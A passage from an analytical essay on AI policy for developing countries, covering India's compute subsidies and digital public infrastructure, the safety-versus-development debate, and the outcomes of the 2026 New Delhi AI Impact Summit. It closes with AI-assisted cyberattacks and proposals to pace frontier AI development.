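Still, Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, used chips from the pool to train a model designed for Indian languages, which it presented in February 2026. The model has 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It doesn't match the best American models, but it doesn't have to, which supports the Countdown report's advice that India shouldn't compete to build the most advanced systems.

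Subsidies make chips cheaper for Indian users without making India less dependent on imports. India's monthly imports of AI-related hardware rose from between $700 million and $1 billion in 2025 to over $2 billion in April 2026, according to BasisPoint Insight's *From Oil to AI*. The customs categories include some products unrelated to AI, so the trend is more reliable than the exact amounts.

### How much independence is realistic

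Almost no state can achieve full sovereignty over AI. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the United States depends on a foreign supplier. A poorer country would also need data centres, engineers and a lot of electricity. The World Bank advises governments to weigh the costs before promoting domestic data centres, which need affordable power, good connections and plenty of local customers. It suggests regional data centres and subsidies for researchers and small businesses as other ways to widen access.

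That allows partial independence. A government could keep health records and essential services on machines it controls and rent the rest from more than one provider. ECES's recommendation to supplement the global cloud companies rather than replace them fits this approach well.

Compute isn't always the main obstacle either. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, so people there were using AI heavily without owning the machines behind it. But use remains very limited in low-income countries, and the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* lists connectivity, local data and skills as barriers alongside compute. The speaker on Togo said the country still struggled with internet access and reliable electricity. In Cairo, participants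 considered training and keeping talent the most critical step.

An infrastructure fund that bought only chips would therefore do more for Vietnam than for Togo. For the poorest countries, the same money might achieve more if spent on electricity, internet connections and training.

### Privacy, exclusion and foreign apps

One risk of DPI is that a common identity number makes it easier to combine a person's records from different services, which helps AI developers but also governments that want to watch their citizens. India passed a data protection law in 2023 but only published the detailed rules in November 2025, and gave organisations up to 18 months to comply. Sarma's condition that DPI must protect privacy has therefore had little legal testing. He has also not been entirely consistent about regulation. In 2025 he and his co-editors warned that the new privacy rules "could stifle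 innovation", while the Countdown report makes data protection a priority.

People without documents may be left out altogether. Participants in Dubai raised this problem for nomadic and undocumented groups, and hoped that better technology and more public trust would help. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand, by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, gives good evidence that such systems can cause harm. Requiring Aadhaar fingerprint checks for food rations did not by itself reduce theft and waste, and it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered their Aadhaar number with the scheme. A model trained on data from such a system would also have the least information about the people the system had excluded.

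Nor has DPI kept foreign companies out. India built UPI and sets its rules, but Srinivasan and colleagues report that two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle about 85% of UPI payments. Google owns Google Pay, and the American retailer Walmart owns most of PhonePe. The body that runs UPI wants to limit each app to 30% of the market, but at the end of 2024 it postponed the limit for another two years. A country that copies the system to keep control of its data would also need rules on competition and on what payment apps may do with customers' records.

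## Safety and development: the dispute, and what the New Delhi summit showed

Sarma takes a mild position on how much effort governments should put into making AI safe. Sarma and colleagues expect attention to move towards AI's uses while safety stays important, as do Yadav and colleagues. Neither group explains which should take priority when safety and development conflict, so it would be wrong to present Sarma as an opponent of safety work.

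The Countdown report gives more specific practical advice. Participants at ORF's events saw no universal "gold standards" for AI safety and preferred to check each use of AI separately, so a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's chatbot would face different tests. They also favoured regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. Participants in a Barcelona session proposed sandboxes for health AI that would link Indian and European health data systems. The report itself warns that overly prescriptive rules can hold back innovation.

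Rules based on use work well for a tool with one purpose, but less well for a general-purpose model, which one person can use to plan a lesson and another to write malicious software. Neither a health regulator nor a banking regulator would naturally test whether a model can write malicious software. The Countdown report comes closest to addressing this problem in its account of a New Delhi event on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Panellists there wanted early-warning mechanisms to catch risks before they spread, but the report's recommendations do not include them.

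### Where the $15.7 trillion comes from

Sarma and colleagues also wrote that AI could add $15.7 trillion to global GDP by 2030. They gave no source, but the figure matches an estimate in *Sizing the prize* (2017), by the consultancy PwC. That estimate is in 2016 prices and predates ChatGPT by five years.

| Region | Estimated gain in 2030 | Gain as a share of the region's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | $7.0 trillion | 26.1% |
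| North America | $3.7 trillion | 14.5% |
| Northern Europe | $1.8 trillion | 9.9% |
| Rest of the world | $1.2 trillion | 5.6% |
| Developed Asia | $0.9 trillion | 10.4% |
| Southern Europe | $0.7 trillion | 11.5% |
| Latin America | $0.5 trillion | 5.4% |

Latin America and the "rest of the world", which would have to include Africa and India, together get about 11% of the total. PwC expected developing countries to gain less because they would adopt AI more slowly. The estimate therefore only weakly supports a development agenda in the Global South, and if anything it fits the complaint that most of the gains go elsewhere.

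PwC's newer *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) estimates that AI could raise global output by up to 15 percentage points by 2035, but by only 8 if trust and cooperation are lower, and by 1 in a pessimistic scenario. PwC sells advice on AI, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. The scenarios matter mainly because they assume that growth depends on responsible use, which makes safety partly a condition of development and not simply a constraint on it.

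### The case for development first

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, opens with this remark, which sums up the development-first view well. A poor country already loses lives to disease and opportunities to bad schools, while the harm from future frontier models is uncertain. If AI can help with health or farming, delaying its use also harms people. A government that builds no frontier models also has little power to make them safer, so its few specialists may achieve more by bringing useful tools to people.

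Some of those tools exist. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian nonprofit Digital Green showed an assistant that gives farmers spoken advice in 15 languages (Davison, 2026, *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). According to Diplomatist, the summit's change of name from "safety" to "impact" marked a move from caution to something countries actually want.

African governments mostly share these priorities, at least in their policy documents. Iluobe and Selvan rated the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union. All 14 put a high emphasis on development. The researchers rated the emphasis on safety low in six countries and high in only two, Nigeria and Morocco. They coded the documents by hand. The strategies also show what governments want to be seen doing, which may differ from what they do.

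Iluobe and Selvan give two replies to the argument that safety is a luxury good, something countries attend to once they have met basic needs. The first is that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening in Africa. The second is that the choice between safety and opportunity is partly political, because large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent. The first reply is stronger. Company influence may explain why a ministry neglects safety, but the ministry would have too few staff even without that influence.

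### The case for frontier safety first

A country cannot keep out every harm that comes from a model built elsewhere. If a model helped someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, people in Malawi could suffer as well as people in California, and Malawi would have fewer doctors and engineers to respond. Some of these harms might be irreversible, so governments could not safely wait to learn from the first disaster.

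The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which continues work begun at the UK summit, is the main scientific reference for this view. In a foreword, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlights model testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to add particular safeguards if tests show that its model has crossed a threshold. He also calls the world's methods for managing AI risk immature and short of quantitative benchmarks, which agrees with what ORF's participants said about missing gold standards. Vaishnaw wants these gaps closed alongside innovation, while the Countdown report uses them to argue for flexible rules.

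Iluobe and Selvan add slower dangers, such as AI concentrating power in a few states or companies and weakening democratic control. They argue that no national parliament can handle these alone. This is convincing, but a country such as Benin could agree and still have no way to inspect a model in San Francisco. The argument for frontier safety therefore also supports giving such countries a share in testing and rule-making.

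### Safety as developing countries' own interest

Many researchers in developing countries reject the choice between the first two views. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, argue that Africa has safety problems of its own and needs institutions to deal with them. During Kenya's 2022 elections, AI-altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false claims that worsened ethnic tension. OpenAI later reported an attempt to use ChatGPT to influence Ghana's presidential election. Yet only 26.8% of the states that Segun and colleagues assessed showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. The researchers want an African AI safety institute and tests in at least 25 African languages.

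A model that behaves well in English may fail in another language. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. A pregnant woman whose waters have broken may use a local phrase that literally means "thrown away water", and a health chatbot that translates it word for word could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, who runs an African language centre, said that in a place with severe gender inequality, a farming assistant with a male voice could increase violence against women who use it. These are illustrations of risk, not test results, but a test in English would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

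Research ICT Africa objects that global safety discussions often focus on frontier risks and ignore harms already common in its region, such as targeted hate and discrimination. Vaishnaw's foreword is closer to this view than readers might expect from its setting, because he ties safety in the Global South to inclusion and capable institutions.

### Which harms, whose budget and who pays for tests

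Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's AI programme, said at the same session that nobody disagrees with the need for safe and trusted AI. People agree on that phrase, but much less on what to spend money on. Someone who expects catastrophic misuse of AI within a few years will want scarce experts to test for it now, while someone running a clinic will worry more about a chatbot that misunderstands patients today. The clinic's problem is more certain and easier to fix locally. The catastrophe would be far worse, and preventing it requires action in the countries that build the models. A developing country can reasonably spend most of its own money on problems like the clinic's and use its diplomacy to address the risk of catastrophe.

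Safety work doesn't always compete with development. A health ministry that tests a chatbot in its patients' languages makes the service both safer and more useful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) likewise treats safe adoption and the sharing of benefits as one agenda. But a national laboratory for studying loss of control over advanced AI would compete with development, because it would need specialists whom schools, hospitals and companies also want.

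Who pays is a harder question. Chair's centre works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful, community-led testing could spread to thousands of languages and continue after a single study. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, an IT services company, said companies don't build safety into their financial plans, because "there is no penalty of not being safe".

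Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, proposed using government purchasing to shape the market. A health ministry could penalize suppliers that skip testing by refusing to buy a chatbot unless the supplier had paid for independent tests in the languages its patients speak. This would work best for large customers such as India. For languages with few paying users, donors or governments would probably have to fund the tests, perhaps through regional institutions.

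### What countries agreed in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit of 16 to 21 February 2026 brought these differences to a very large audience. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. Attendance was 600,000, compared with roughly 1,000 in Paris, but the figures aren't quite comparable because the Indian event was open to the public and many visitors came looking for jobs or funding.

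Countries kept joining the summit declaration after the event, three of them within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts count all 92 as countries.

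About 41 of the 90 countries, or 46%, are from the Global South, counted the same way as at the earlier summits, compared with roughly a third in Paris. Research ICT Africa puts the Global South's share at 75% and the Global North's at 35%, but these add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. The list includes twelve African countries but not Nigeria or South Africa, although the Countdown report had named South Africa as a partner for its proposed coalition.

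No result of the summit is legally binding.

| Result | Who joined or founded it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries and two organisations | Shared principles on access, growth, skills, science and trusted AI |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 25 countries and organisations | Wider access to basic AI resources |
| Frontier AI Impact Commitments | 13 companies | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |
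| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Five research and civil society organisations | Independent testing and advocacy |

The New Delhi declaration does not use the word "safety". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the UK declaration, 14 in Seoul's and 6 in Paris's. The New Delhi text instead has a passage on "secure and trusted AI" that supports voluntary measures led by industry. Part of the change is in wording. A summit working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tests and tools, and the declaration recognises a Trusted AI Commons with much the same purpose.

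The softer wording may have helped persuade the United States to sign, after it had refused to do so in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" and that a focus on safety harms competition. His government endorsed the declaration anyway. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global rules. India therefore gained a signature that France had not, but on a less demanding text.

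### The companies' promises and the new research network

Thirteen AI developers made the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI among them. The companies promised to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve testing in neglected languages and cultural settings. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) notes that companies keep "flexibility" over how they test, which could make their results hard to compare.

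The promise on languages addresses one of the main complaints of researchers in developing countries. Neither promise covers dangerous capabilities, the subject of the safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control, but that none of these reached the official outcome.

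The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began its work at the summit on 20 February. Its founders come from India and Brazil as well as from international research groups, and include Aneja's lab and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. They planned five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidelines for government purchasing
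- better methods of evaluation, applied first to effects on jobs
- a study of whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers.

Of the summit's results, this one best matches the view of safety as a local interest, because researchers close to the users would do the testing. But it has no power over companies, and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several similar networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

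There is little evidence of follow-through. In late April, Singh and colleagues still described putting the summit's platforms into operation as future work. The network's first projects run until early 2027, so it is too soon to call them a failure. In September, the Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged India to use legislation to shape AI safety and set an example for emerging economies. That would go well beyond what governments agreed in February.

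### How supporters and critics judged the summit

Singh and colleagues think the summit established that spreading AI's benefits is a proper aim of international cooperation and need not wait until safety questions are settled. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, one of the network's founders, saw a "third way" between American deregulation and European rules. She described countries starting by asking how to build safe and useful technology for their own development. But she also told Davison that she didn't see why the technology couldn't slow down.

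A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the summit series had already diluted its original safety purpose. Alanoca and Okolo saw New Delhi as continuing a shift, begun in Paris, from governance towards innovation and national champions. Research ICT Africa welcomed the broader support but called the commitments "operationally thin" and regretted that middle powers had formed no new coalition. Mishra (2026) argues in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* that India cared more about investment from big technology companies than about an alliance with other developing countries.

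The investment was large. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion over two years, but much of the money that two conglomerates pledged would arrive long after that. Reliance, ORF's largest domestic donor, pledged $110 billion of AI and data infrastructure over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035.

The critics are right that the summit created no duties and weakened the language on safety, but it also gave more attention to problems that matter in poorer countries, especially testing in local languages, as its supporters say. Sarma and his co-authors correctly predicted this shift in attention. Their assurance that safety would keep its importance was less accurate, at least judging by the text that governments signed.

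### Cyberattacks and proposals to slow frontier development

Later in 2026 attention moved back towards safety. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

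These attacks weaken the claim that risks from advanced AI are remote from developing countries. Sarma and colleagues had praised the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of frugal innovation. Cheap, capable models help a start-up in Nairobi, but they also help a criminal who wants to attack a hospital there. Most of the detailed evidence so far comes from rich countries, but a poorer country with few security staff may notice and report fewer of the attacks it suffers.

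The same evidence partly supports the development-first side. The British agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. A developing country can therefore largely protect itself with updated software, backups and trained staff, which it needs for digital development anyway. Participants at ORF's Abu Dhabi event had made a similar point in January when they described cybersecurity as enabling AI adoption. But ordinary security would do much less against a model with truly new abilities, and preventing that danger depends mainly on the companies building such models and their governments.

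More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

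A wait of two or three months would do most developing countries very little harm, since they could keep using existing models while the building of the next one was delayed. They could benefit from the outside testing without paying for it. But American officials would decide what to test, and could easily leave out the languages and local uses that the New Delhi network wants to examine. A clinic in Malawi would be safer from some frontier risks but would still have no assurance that its chatbot understood patients.
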